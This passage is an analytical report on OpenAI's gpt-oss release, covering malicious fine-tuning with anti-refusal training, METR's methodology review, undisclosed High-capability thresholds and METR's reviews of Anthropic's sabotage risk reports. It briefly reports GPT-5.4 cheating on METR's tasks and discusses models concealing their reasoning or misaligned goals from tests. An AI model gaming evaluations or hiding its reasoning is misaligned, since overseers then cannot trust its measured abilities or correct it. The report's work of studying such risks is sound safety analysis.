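It also had evidence from people who had used the model. SecureBio gave ChatGPT Agent ten very hard biology questions that required extensive literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio also found it better than earlier models at identifying practical ways to cause harm. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests, and saw substantial potential for it to help people with some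 laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

This evidence may well justify treating ChatGPT Agent differently. SecureBio had judged the tuned gpt-oss less reliable than o3 overall, so OpenAI had a reason to place gpt-oss below the High threshold. But the gpt-oss model card contains no equivalent of the seven-expert exercise, even though gpt-oss was the release OpenAI could not reverse. In the paper, OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 but not with ChatGPT Agent, so readers can't tell how far gpt-oss was from a model that OpenAI did treat as High.

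Caution was also easier with ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI could call it High, add safeguards and launch it the same day. The same finding for gpt-oss would probably have stopped the release. Nothing published shows that this difference influenced the SAG, but it is a good reason to want the criteria in writing beforehand.

### Two answers to METR

OpenAI first answered METR's request for clear High criteria in the paper, where Wallace and colleagues describe "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more".

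Wallace and colleagues were describing how OpenAI judges the overall risk of a release, for which safeguards are relevant. METR was asking a slightly different question, about when a model counts as High. Under the Preparedness Framework, that is a question about capability and comes before safeguards. METR objected that OpenAI had not said, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to exceed.

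METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. This time OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had preregistered them. METR was already bound by a nondisclosure agreement, so a wish to keep the thresholds from the public does not explain why OpenAI withheld them from METR.

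The two answers are compatible because OpenAI's policy combines indicative thresholds with holistic judgment. If a model stays below those thresholds, the SAG may conclude that it is not High and recommend no further action. The policy is less clear about what happens when a model crosses only some of them, as o3 and gpt-oss would have done if the thresholds were the expert baselines.

OpenAI has published at least one threshold. In the model card, it says it uses the experts' score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench as an "indicative threshold". It also says gpt-oss did not meet the High thresholds on complex protocol debugging, which suggests that the protocol tests mattered a lot. It does not say whether the baselines for the other biology tests are thresholds too.

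The Preparedness Framework does not explicitly require OpenAI to publish its thresholds. It does commit OpenAI to publishing its reasoning for a deployment decision and any other decisive context about the model, with redactions where necessary, such as to protect safety or intellectual property. It is hard to see how publishing a test's threshold would help someone build a weapon or copy a model.

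### What preregistration would have to settle

Scientists preregister a study by recording what they will measure, and how they will interpret it, before they see the results. This makes it harder to change the standard afterwards to suit the outcome. OpenAI's thresholds could constrain its decision about gpt-oss only if the record settled several things:

- **When OpenAI wrote it.** The record would have to predate the tuned model's scores, and someone outside OpenAI would have to be able to confirm the date.
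- **Which test conditions apply.** o3's corrected score on ProtocolQA shows that contamination alone can move a model across a baseline. The record should therefore specify the version of the test, the tools, the blocked websites and the number of attempts.
- **Which baseline counts.** For ProtocolQA, OpenAI could have chosen 42% or 54%.
- **How the results combine.** A list of thresholds does not determine a verdict when a model passes three tests and fails one.
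- **What happens when a model crosses the line.** The SAG might have to treat the model as High, or at least order a deeper investigation.

The record would also need a procedure for changes. METR thinks a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and not update them for each new model, but acknowledges that this is difficult when new benchmarks appear. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. OpenAI could have done this with TroubleshootingBench by giving METR the 36.4% figure before testing gpt-oss.

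A private record still has some value because it can stop OpenAI's own staff from changing the threshold under pressure, if someone inside the company is willing to enforce it. But outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the record exists and that the SAG followed it.

### The case for judgment

Other developers have also withheld this kind of information. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the chemical and biological testing that OpenAI reported for o3 with Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a reporting standard under which developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusions. None of the three companies stated this concretely. Anthropic came closest, publishing thresholds for individual benchmarks but not a rule for combining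 them.

Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons for not binding itself to fixed numbers. The science of evaluation is young, and experts can reasonably disagree about how much weight a test deserves. On the virology test, for example, a threshold fixed on the easier format would have missed o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% when OpenAI used that format, which asked them to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio asked them to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

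The case of ChatGPT Agent is perhaps the best argument for letting OpenAI use its judgment. A rule that required a model to beat the experts on ProtocolQA would have put ChatGPT Agent below High, while OpenAI's discretion led to the more cautious result. But the same discretion would also let OpenAI explain away a worrying score.

Reed and colleagues propose a middle course in which a company would publish in advance the results that would indicate substantially more risk than it expected, but would not promise to follow them mechanically. It could revise its interpretation later, as long as readers could see that it had. This would have been a small burden on OpenAI for gpt-oss. The SAG could still have treated ChatGPT Agent as High on other evidence, and METR could have checked the gpt-oss verdict against a standard that existed before the results.

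### Ryan Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did not think OpenAI's evaluations ruled out High biological capability. After the release, he estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect fit OpenAI's definition, and a 35% chance for o3.

These are one person's rough guesses, but the figure for o3 matters because OpenAI's argument depends on having classified o3 correctly. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that OpenAI misclassified o3 can accept every comparison in the paper and still worry about gpt-oss.

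Greenblatt tentatively supported the release. He thought the choice of outside experts was reasonable and was fairly happy with the evaluations, though he thought OpenAI had put only low to moderate effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. He objected to how OpenAI got from the scores to its verdict, and noted that it was unclear what the experts thought of that step.

Whether his estimate justifies treating gpt-oss as High also depends on the standard of proof. If the chance was 25%, the SAG was probably correct to conclude that gpt-oss was below High. But OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence. A one-in-four chance might well have been enough to treat gpt-oss as High too if OpenAI had applied the same precaution.

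### What OpenAI has published since

In May 2026, OpenAI described its approach in more detail in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework's second tier of chemical and biological risk uses almost the same wording as the definition of High. OpenAI says the tiers quantify a model's capabilities, but it still gives no numbers, only descriptions and examples, such as giving a non-specialist information comparable to a conversation with an expert.

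The document is more explicit about the standard of proof. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It also says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold, which is close to what Reed and colleagues want companies to publish.

OpenAI applied the precautionary standard again on 7 August 2026, this time in cybersecurity. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, the level above High, in a forthcoming model called Astra. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores or numerical threshold.

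Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, a year after the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had still not published the full set of biology thresholds it told METR it had preregistered.

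## Whether the review changed the analysis, its conclusion or the release

The outside review changed how OpenAI reported its fine-tuning experiments, and it probably changed the data OpenAI used to train the biology version of gpt-oss-120b. Nothing published shows that it changed the decision to release the model or the verdict of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that the model was below High capability. This doesn't mean that the review failed, because even very good reviewers would have left the verdict alone if the analysis was already sound.

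The review could have affected the reporting, the method, the measured scores, the SAG's conclusion or the decision to release. A change to one of these would not necessarily change the next. For example, OpenAI could rewrite a paragraph without training the model differently, or train the model differently without raising its scores. Showing that the review caused a change is also harder than showing that a change occurred, because OpenAI might have made the same change without any advice.

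| Level | What changed around the time of the review | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | OpenAI explained its assumptions, baselines and refusal data more fully | Perhaps some of it, but probably not before the release |
| Method | OpenAI added protocols with deliberate errors to the biology training | Unclear, because its researchers had noticed the same weakness |
| Measured scores | Some ProtocolQA scores moved by a few points | Unclear |
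| The SAG's conclusion | No known change | No change to explain |
| The release | OpenAI delayed it by about three weeks, with no known link to the review | Unclear |

### Reporting

The evidence that the review led to changes is strongest for reporting, because METR had read OpenAI's draft and could compare it with the published paper. METR writes that "as a result of our recommendation" OpenAI explained that it used ProtocolQA to measure a kind of error detection that the other benchmarks could not. METR has some reason to overstate its own influence, but it also marked one of its urgent recommendations as only partially addressed.

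OpenAI reports in the model card that it added language about the attacker's resources to the paper and edited the text on ProtocolQA. Neither edit took much work. A careful referee might have asked for both when the researchers later submitted the paper to a conference, but the weights were already public by then.

METR asked OpenAI for clear High criteria. Wallace and colleagues write that their paper "does not aim to make a final determination on the risk level", which they leave to OpenAI's holistic process, and METR quotes the second half of that sentence as OpenAI's answer. If OpenAI wrote the sentence in response to METR, the request led it to claim less in the paper, but not to explain how it would decide the risk level.

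### Who thought of the protocol data?

The most important change to the method was the training set of laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. OpenAI and METR both present it as a response to the reviewers. Wallace and colleagues, however, say they built the set because "initial experiments" had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols.

Both accounts can be true. METR had read a detailed description of the training data, and it would have been unlikely to recommend data more like ProtocolQA if the description already included plenty. So OpenAI probably added the set after METR's advice. But OpenAI's researchers could see the same gap in their own results, and a team trying to raise a model's scores will naturally look at the lowest one. Without the advice, they might have thought of the data set a few weeks later, or they might already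 have planned it.

The paper does not make clear which model the initial experiments used. They could be the o4-mini experiments that the reviewers read about, or an early run on gpt-oss that the reviewers never saw. If they were the o4-mini experiments, the reviewers and the researchers were looking at the same evidence, and it would be hard to tell who noticed the problem first, even with both groups' notes.

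The training mix also included BioLP-bench, a public benchmark of how well language models understand biological laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues do not say when they added it. If it was in the mix before the review, OpenAI was already working on the weakness, and METR's advice led it to extend that work.

### When did work on TroubleshootingBench begin?

OpenAI also lists TroubleshootingBench, its new test of unpublished protocols, among its responses to the reviewers. Building the test involved a lot of work, so it is doubtful that the whole project began with the review.

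The scientists submitted at least 100 protocols and had to write three questions for each, for a total of at least 300 questions. If all 12 specialists in the expert baseline answered all 52 questions in their version, OpenAI also had to collect and grade 624 answers.

OpenAI may have chosen to spend longer on the new evaluation than the 14 business days it allowed for a recommendation, but it seems more likely that the work started before the reviewers gave their advice. In the model card, OpenAI says it "implemented" the evaluation, which could mean that it added an existing set of questions to its testing system.

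OpenAI did not report the benchmark for ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025 but did report it for gpt-oss 19 days later, which is weak evidence that it was not ready much earlier. The reviewers may have persuaded OpenAI to finish the benchmark sooner, or to use it for gpt-oss instead of saving it for a later model. Either would be a useful influence, though a smaller one than prompting OpenAI to create the benchmark.

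### What the extra biology data did to the score

If the review affected scores, the effect is most likely to appear on ProtocolQA, because METR aimed its advice about training data at this test. Wallace and colleagues report scores for gpt-oss with anti-refusal training and browsing, and for the same combination with extra biology data. The last column converts each percentage into a number of questions out of 108.

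| | ProtocolQA score | Equivalent number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss with anti-refusal training and browsing | 25.6% | 27.6 |
| The same, with the extra biology data | 28.2% | 30.5 |
| o3 with anti-refusal training and browsing | 39.2% | 42.3 |
| Median expert | 42% | 45.4 |
| Higher expert baseline | 54% | 58.3 |

With the extra data, gpt-oss answered just under three more questions correctly, which closed roughly a sixth of its gap to the median expert. It still would have needed about 15 more correct answers to match the median expert and 28 more to match the higher baseline.

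Some or all of the 2.6-point gain could be noise. For a score of about 27% on 108 questions, the usual estimate of sampling error is √(0.27 × 0.73/108), or 4.3 percentage points, so each score has a 95% margin of error of roughly eight points in either direction. The comparison between the two versions is somewhat more precise because both answered the same questions, but 2.6 points is still a small difference. The remaining 13.8-point gap to the median expert is much harder to attribute to chance.

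The 2.6 points also don't measure METR's contribution, because the extra data included other biology and chemistry material, and the researchers report no score for a version that left out only the protocol errors. The protocol errors might have raised the score by more than 2.6 points while something else lowered it, or they might have had no effect.

Two quite different explanations fit a result like this:

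- **The first analysis was sound.** gpt-oss was already near its limit on this skill, so more relevant training had little left to bring out. METR's advice was good, and the answer was reassuring.
- **The recommendations were too limited to overturn it.** The 14-day limit left room for a synthetic data set, but probably not for a much larger one written by laboratory scientists. An attacker with more time could try that.

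A small gain would be likely if the first analysis was sound, but also if it was inadequate and the new data were too limited to expose the problem, so it is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gain this small had a 90% chance of occurring under the first explanation and an 80% chance under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would then give the first a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

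A large gain would have been far more informative. If the data had raised gpt-oss's score to 45%, above the median expert, that would have shown that the earlier method had missed something, and the SAG would have had a harder decision. OpenAI deserves some credit for running an experiment that could have produced an unwelcome result.

OpenAI could have learned more by training gpt-oss on increasing amounts of protocol data and plotting the scores. If the scores had levelled off, that would have supported the idea that gpt-oss was near its limit, but if they had kept rising, an attacker with more data could presumably have gone further. The paper does plot progress during training, but only on the Gryphon long-form questions, where gpt-oss had already passed the expert baseline.

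The newer virology test, another change that OpenAI credits to the reviewers, did not make gpt-oss look more dangerous. The version with only anti-refusal training scored 42.2% on the text-only questions. Adding browsing lowered the score to 38.2%, and adding the biology data as well lowered it to 36.4%. All three scores are above the experts' average of 22% on the original test with images. gpt-oss had also beaten the experts' average on the older test, so the change gave OpenAI a more suitable test without reversing the comparison with experts.

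### A correction that may have had another cause

A correction to ProtocolQA seems to have changed o3's score by more than the extra biology data changed gpt-oss's. The o3 score fell from 43% in April 2025 to 39.2% in the gpt-oss paper, though other differences in test conditions may explain some of the drop.

It is unclear whether the review led to the correction. METR mentions the correction under its request for more robustness checks, which suggests a link, but does not say who found the fault. OpenAI had already lowered o3's score in its ChatGPT Agent system card on 17 July, so the people testing that product may have found the problem independently. Alternatively, METR's request may have come first and prompted the correction for both products. Neither organisation has published the date of the recommendations.

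The reviewers read results for o4-mini, so there is no clear score for gpt-oss from before the review. OpenAI may never have had a full analysis of gpt-oss that was free of the reviewers' influence, which makes their effect on the model's scores very hard to measure.

### The SAG's conclusion

METR says its recommendations went to the SAG as well as to OpenAI's researchers, so the SAG had the chance to consider them. There is little other public evidence about their effect on the SAG's conclusion.

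In the model card, OpenAI reports the SAG's finding that gpt-oss did not reach High capability "even with robust fine-tuning". OpenAI does not say there whether the SAG had formed a provisional view before the review, or how confident it was afterwards. The recommendations could have made the SAG more confident in the method, or left it with doubts that it judged too small to matter, but a verdict only on whether the model is High would not show either effect. OpenAI declined the proposal to drop ProtocolQA, which was the most direct challenge to the criteria.

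When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it summarised the reviewers' advice, its own response and the results of SecureBio's tests, but did not say whether METR, SecureBio or Daniel Kang agreed that the model was below the High capability threshold. METR's later account describes how OpenAI handled METR's recommendations, but does not say whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reached the right conclusion.

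Outside tests by SecureBio, separate from the methodology review, led OpenAI to do more work on the other question, whether gpt-oss would advance what open-weight models could do in biology. SecureBio found the tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI then ran further comparisons internally, partly because it was unsure about the browsing setup used for R1-0528, and found that Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were competitive with the tuned gpt-oss.

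An outside result that was slightly awkward for OpenAI led to more testing, and OpenAI's own tests then produced a more favorable result. This was reasonable, because two new models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had changed what attackers could already download. But Wallace and colleagues say that these models came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so SecureBio had not made the comparison that settled the question.

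### The decision to release

Any effect of the review on the release would have been even less direct. Wallace and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". If the reviewers improved those results, they indirectly contributed to the decision too. But the results could have contributed to the decision without changing it, and OpenAI had been saying publicly since March that it would release an open-weight model.

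OpenAI's leaders may also have been unwilling to release the weights without some outside check on the method. In that case the review would have mattered a great deal, although it did not change the verdict. OpenAI has not said that they were unwilling, and its policy did not require such a check.

The July delay is the only visible change to the release that might have come from the review. BGR reported that Altman announced the delay on 11 July. That left OpenAI 16 business days before the day of the release, two more than the 14 it allowed for acting on a recommendation.

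The match is suggestive but could easily be a coincidence. OpenAI may have used the time to test the new Chinese models, rerun evaluations for its own reasons or finish work unrelated to the fine-tuning. If the reviewers had already sent their recommendations by early July, OpenAI might have acted on most of them before it announced the delay.

### What changed between versions of the paper

Wallace and colleagues removed their statement about the release decision only from the conference version of the paper. It remains in the abstract on OpenAI's website and in a revised preprint. The most noticeable addition to the preprint's opening pages is a citation of new research on filtering pretraining data.

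Anonymous review may explain the new wording in the conference abstract by Wallace and colleagues, which could otherwise look like a retreat from the claim that the research had affected the release. The conference hides authors' names from its referees, so researchers have to remove wording that would identify them. "Our decision to release the model" would have revealed that the paper came from OpenAI. The conference abstract also refers to "the OpenAI gpt-oss model", as an outsider would. The researchers may have kept the anonymous wording after the conference accepted the paper.

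These versions are little help in measuring the reviewers' influence, because OpenAI published all of them after the review. The useful comparison is between the draft the reviewers read and the paper OpenAI published on 5 August.

### The passage METR removed

In its account, METR originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper when discussing its request for clear High criteria. It removed this at the request of OpenAI, which considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

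The passage would have been direct evidence of a change related to the recommendation that probably mattered most to the verdict. The change might not have been what METR wanted, though. OpenAI might have added an explanation that METR found too vague, or deleted a clearer statement of its criteria from the draft. The differences might also have been trivial. METR writes that OpenAI "clarified" how it makes its determinations, which fits an addition slightly better than a deletion, but a single verb is weak evidence.

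OpenAI did allow METR to say that it had removed a passage, what the passage was about and why OpenAI objected. Readers therefore know that evidence of this kind exists, but they can't check METR's judgment against it or find out whether the paper became more or less explicit about the threshold for High capability between the draft and the release.

### How much influence OpenAI claims

OpenAI's claims about the review are mostly modest. In the model card, it says the changes "strengthened our evaluation process" and made the paper and the card clearer. In its November 2025 post on external testing, it goes a little further and credits the feedback with changes to the fine-tuning itself. Given the protocol data, that claim is probably true, though OpenAI's researchers might have had the same idea on their own.

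OpenAI also writes in the post that the assessors highlighted "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed" through the feedback process. This is harder to accept. The lack of clear criteria for High capability was highly relevant to the decision, and less than a month earlier METR had described it as only partially addressed.

OpenAI also says the post will explain how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions". For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it says the judgments of experts who had tried the models formed part of the overall deployment assessment. It makes no comparable statement about the gpt-oss methodology review. OpenAI has not claimed that the reviewers changed the SAG's mind or the release, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not proving that they did.

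Reviewers can also influence work before they read it. If OpenAI's researchers knew while drafting the paper that METR and the other reviewers would examine it, they may have checked their experiments more carefully or chosen a more demanding method. Comparing the draft with the final paper would not show this, so it could understate the review's influence.

### Records that would settle the matter

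OpenAI probably has most of the records that would answer these questions. Wallace and colleagues thank Lama Ahmad and Cedric Whitney for coordinating the external feedback, so at least two people were responsible for keeping track of it. Four kinds of record would be particularly useful:

- **Dated drafts.** The draft that the reviewers read would show which passages OpenAI changed afterwards. Dated descriptions of the training data would help show whether the protocol errors were METR's idea, and the dates of the first submissions to TroubleshootingBench would show whether that project began before the review. OpenAI could redact any details that might help an attacker.
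- **Before-and-after scores.** OpenAI could publish the o4-mini results that the reviewers saw, along with any early results for gpt-oss and the ProtocolQA scores from before the correction. A score for gpt-oss with all the biology data except the protocol errors would isolate the effect of METR's main suggestion about training.
- **The SAG's record.** Minutes or a written decision could show whether the SAG had a provisional view, which recommendations it discussed and whether it asked for more work because of them. A request for another experiment would count as influence on the SAG even if the result left its verdict unchanged.
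- **A closing statement from each reviewer.** After reading the final results, METR, SecureBio and Kang could each have written a few sentences on whether the evidence supported the verdict and what still worried them. This would have been the cheapest of the four to produce, and OpenAI could have printed the statements in the model card on the day of the release without disclosing any of its drafts.

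## What was unusual about publishing the recommendations, and whether it was repeated

OpenAI often publishes what outside assessors found when they tested its models. With gpt-oss, it also published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had followed and why it had rejected three of the most urgent ones. It does not appear to have done this again. The nearest comparison is a series of reviews that METR wrote of Anthropic's safety reports. They give much more detail about METR's views, but less about how Anthropic responded to each recommendation.

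### OpenAI's usual reports on outside assessors

In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI developers describe their safety practices, OpenAI wrote that it reports assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

Outside organisations tested GPT-5, for example, which OpenAI launched two days after gpt-oss. They examined its capacity for long autonomous work, scheming, planning laboratory experiments and attacking computer systems. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had given testers early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's account of this work covers what the testers examined and what access they had, but not what they advised or how OpenAI replied.

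METR may well have given advice. It sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch. Lucas Sato of METR later said that METR had redacted some context about this report from its public account, but that the redactions didn't affect its conclusions. The public still can't tell whether METR asked for changes or, if it did, how OpenAI responded.

OpenAI's assessors have been fairly frank since then. SecureBio (2026) had access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the models. SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

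After OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90% (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio's summary does not mention whether OpenAI strengthened the safeguards as a result, which an appendix like the one for gpt-oss would have shown.

In one respect, though, OpenAI's ordinary assessments go further than the gpt-oss review did. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025 and concluded that it was a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to the threats METR had considered. METR gave no such verdict on gpt-oss.

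### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose, and released two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

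METR wrote the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) itself and judged Anthropic's conclusion directly. In a set of tables, it rated each major claim on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. METR agreed that the risk was very low. It also published its disagreements, mainly that Opus 4 could in theory reason its way to harmful actions without this being obvious in Anthropic's tests.

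METR's influence is also easier to trace here than in the gpt-oss review. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This exchange is on the public record, whereas nobody outside the gpt-oss review can tell whether METR or OpenAI's researchers first thought of the protocol data.

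An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic then revised its report and addressed many of them, and the published review lists nine minor and three significant issues. Some of these 12 are new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23.

The next review left a fuller record. Anthropic gave METR its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received a draft review two weeks later and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then published reviews of both versions, and recommends that readers use its review of the earlier one (METR, 2026). An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reproduces the issues that METR removed after the revision, including two significant and six minor ones. Readers can't make this kind of before-and-after comparison for gpt-oss because OpenAI treated its draft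 as confidential.

Some of the published disagreements are pointed. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first given more positive answers and changed them after Anthropic followed up, which METR thought might have put pressure on them. METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but it rated itself "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

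| | gpt-oss | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the account of the review? | OpenAI first, then METR 11 weeks later | METR | METR |
| Did METR judge the developer's conclusion? | No | Yes, it agreed | Yes, it agreed but found several supporting claims weak |
| Did METR print its disagreements? | Mainly one, about the criteria for High capability | Yes, 12 issues | Yes, for two versions of the report |
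| What did the developer reply? | OpenAI listed what it had adopted and explained three refusals | METR describes some of Anthropic's answers and changes | METR describes some of Anthropic's answers and changes |
| What control did the developer have over METR's text? | OpenAI had to approve it and had one reference removed | Anthropic reviewed it and changed nothing | Anthropic could veto it, and METR reworded one minor issue |

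OpenAI's disclosure added the developer's side of the exchange. OpenAI published an incomplete list of the recommendations it accepted and rejected for gpt-oss, though readers could not see the original criticism until METR published some of it. By contrast, when METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it, METR's review did not include Anthropic's answer. Anthropic does not seem to have published a list of the recommendations it accepted and rejected.

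METR was not much freer from the developer's control in the Anthropic reviews. Anthropic's veto over the Opus 4.6 review was at least as broad as OpenAI's right of approval. METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future. The main difference was that Anthropic asked for public comment on its whole argument and let METR publish the result almost unchanged.

The reviews also came at different times. Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks when METR reviewed it, and METR writes that it would have been less confident without that uneventful period. This kind of evidence could not have existed for gpt-oss before OpenAI made the irreversible decision to release it, so the gpt-oss reviewers had less evidence, but their advice could still affect the release.

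Anthropic has since repeated the exercise. In May 2026, METR (2026) published another review, again in two versions, of Anthropic's argument about the risks of models that automate AI research.

### OpenAI's later open-weight models

OpenAI released its next open-weight language models less than three months after gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two versions of gpt-oss further trained to label content according to a written policy, such as a website's rules on harassment. OpenAI used no additional biology or cybersecurity data, and it decided that its earlier worst-case work "cross applies" to the new models. OpenAI's summary of the report doesn't mention any new malicious fine-tuning or outside review.

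That decision was reasonable on technical grounds, because anyone who wanted a dangerous model could already start from gpt-oss, and training a model to classify content seems unlikely to make it a much better starting point. But OpenAI reused its earlier verdict without resolving a problem with it. Only six days earlier, METR had published its complaint that OpenAI would not disclose its thresholds for High capability.

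In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. An attacker would probably gain little by fine-tuning it for biology, so its release is weak evidence about whether OpenAI has kept up the practice.

There has been little sign of a larger successor to gpt-oss. OpenAI lists no open-weight language model among its releases from July to early November 2026, which include GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6. None appears in the eight newest entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page in late November 2026, which cover products such as an image generator, a voice model and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI may therefore have had no occasion to repeat the full exercise, at least in the second half of 2026.

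That better explains why there hasn't been another worst-case fine-tuning review than why there hasn't been another list of recommendations and replies. OpenAI could publish such a list for a closed model too. SecureBio and METR still assess OpenAI's closed models, and at least some of their findings warrant a response.

### What happened to methodology review

In its November 2025 post, OpenAI said it hoped to extend methodology review to other cases where outsiders could not practically run the tests themselves or where no external test yet existed. It did not promise to publish the recommendations or its replies.

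OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations, published six months later, covers how evaluators should test a model and report the results, but does not mention methodology review. For instance, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then lowered this to about six after finding that the model had sometimes cheated. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such corrections clearly.

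The guidance places few comparable demands on developers. OpenAI does not recommend that a company publish the advice it receives, say what it changed in response, or explain why it rejected any of it, although OpenAI had done some of this itself less than a year earlier.

OpenAI's other plans suggest that it now gives more priority to helping outsiders run tests. It gives evaluators instructions for bringing out a model's strongest performance, and access to its models' reasoning where they need it to detect deception. It also asks them to include at least one test with Codex, its coding agent. Such help could be more useful than a methodology review when outsiders can do the testing, but it does not replace a review when the test requires large-scale training, as the gpt-oss test did. OpenAI may also have commissioned further methodology reviews without announcing them.

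### Other developers of open-weight models

No other developer of a frontier open-weight model seems to have published a comparable fine-tuning test or an outside review of one, although evidence for late 2026 is limited. When gpt-oss came out, thezvi wrote that Meta and DeepSeek did not visibly ask what malicious fine-tuning could do to their models before releasing them. He thought that, at best, they quickly tested the models as released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no example besides gpt-oss when they surveyed the field in 2026. Chinese or American developers could have run such tests privately, but outsiders could not learn from the results.

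The method could also be useful for closed models, because it can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting misses. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR criticised Anthropic for not using strong methods such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning when it tested the model's ability to conceal its reasoning, and recommended fine-tuning experiments. These would have a different aim from OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, because METR was worried about what the model might do on its own, not about an attacker with the weights.

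### Reactions to the disclosure

The early reactions that thezvi collected were mostly favourable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and reporting which recommendations it had and had not adopted. He did not always follow OpenAI's reasons, but thought it was "great they share info".

Adler also complained that OpenAI had failed to keep an earlier commitment to test all its frontier models this rigorously, and had quietly removed the commitment a few weeks after he pointed out the failure. By his account, the gpt-oss work partly restored what OpenAI had promised.

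David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, disliked the release of frontier models' weights in general but thought OpenAI had handled this one "as responsibly as possible", which he called a very low bar. thezvi said only that it was as responsible as one could expect in practice. He welcomed the consultation with outside experts and wanted similar fine-tuning tests to become standard for closed models too. But he thought releasing gpt-oss was a huge mistake, mainly because Chinese companies could learn from the models and build on them, a risk OpenAI had not asked its reviewers about.

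These commentators reacted within days of the release, when they had only OpenAI's account of the advice. METR made the most substantial criticism in October, when it asked OpenAI to let outsiders scrutinize its undisclosed thresholds for High capability.

A company takes some risk when it publishes the recommendations it rejected, because critics can dispute each rejection. A developer that asks for no advice, or keeps the advice private, avoids that criticism. Adler's response is mildly encouraging, since he credited OpenAI for publishing its reasons even where he found them unconvincing.
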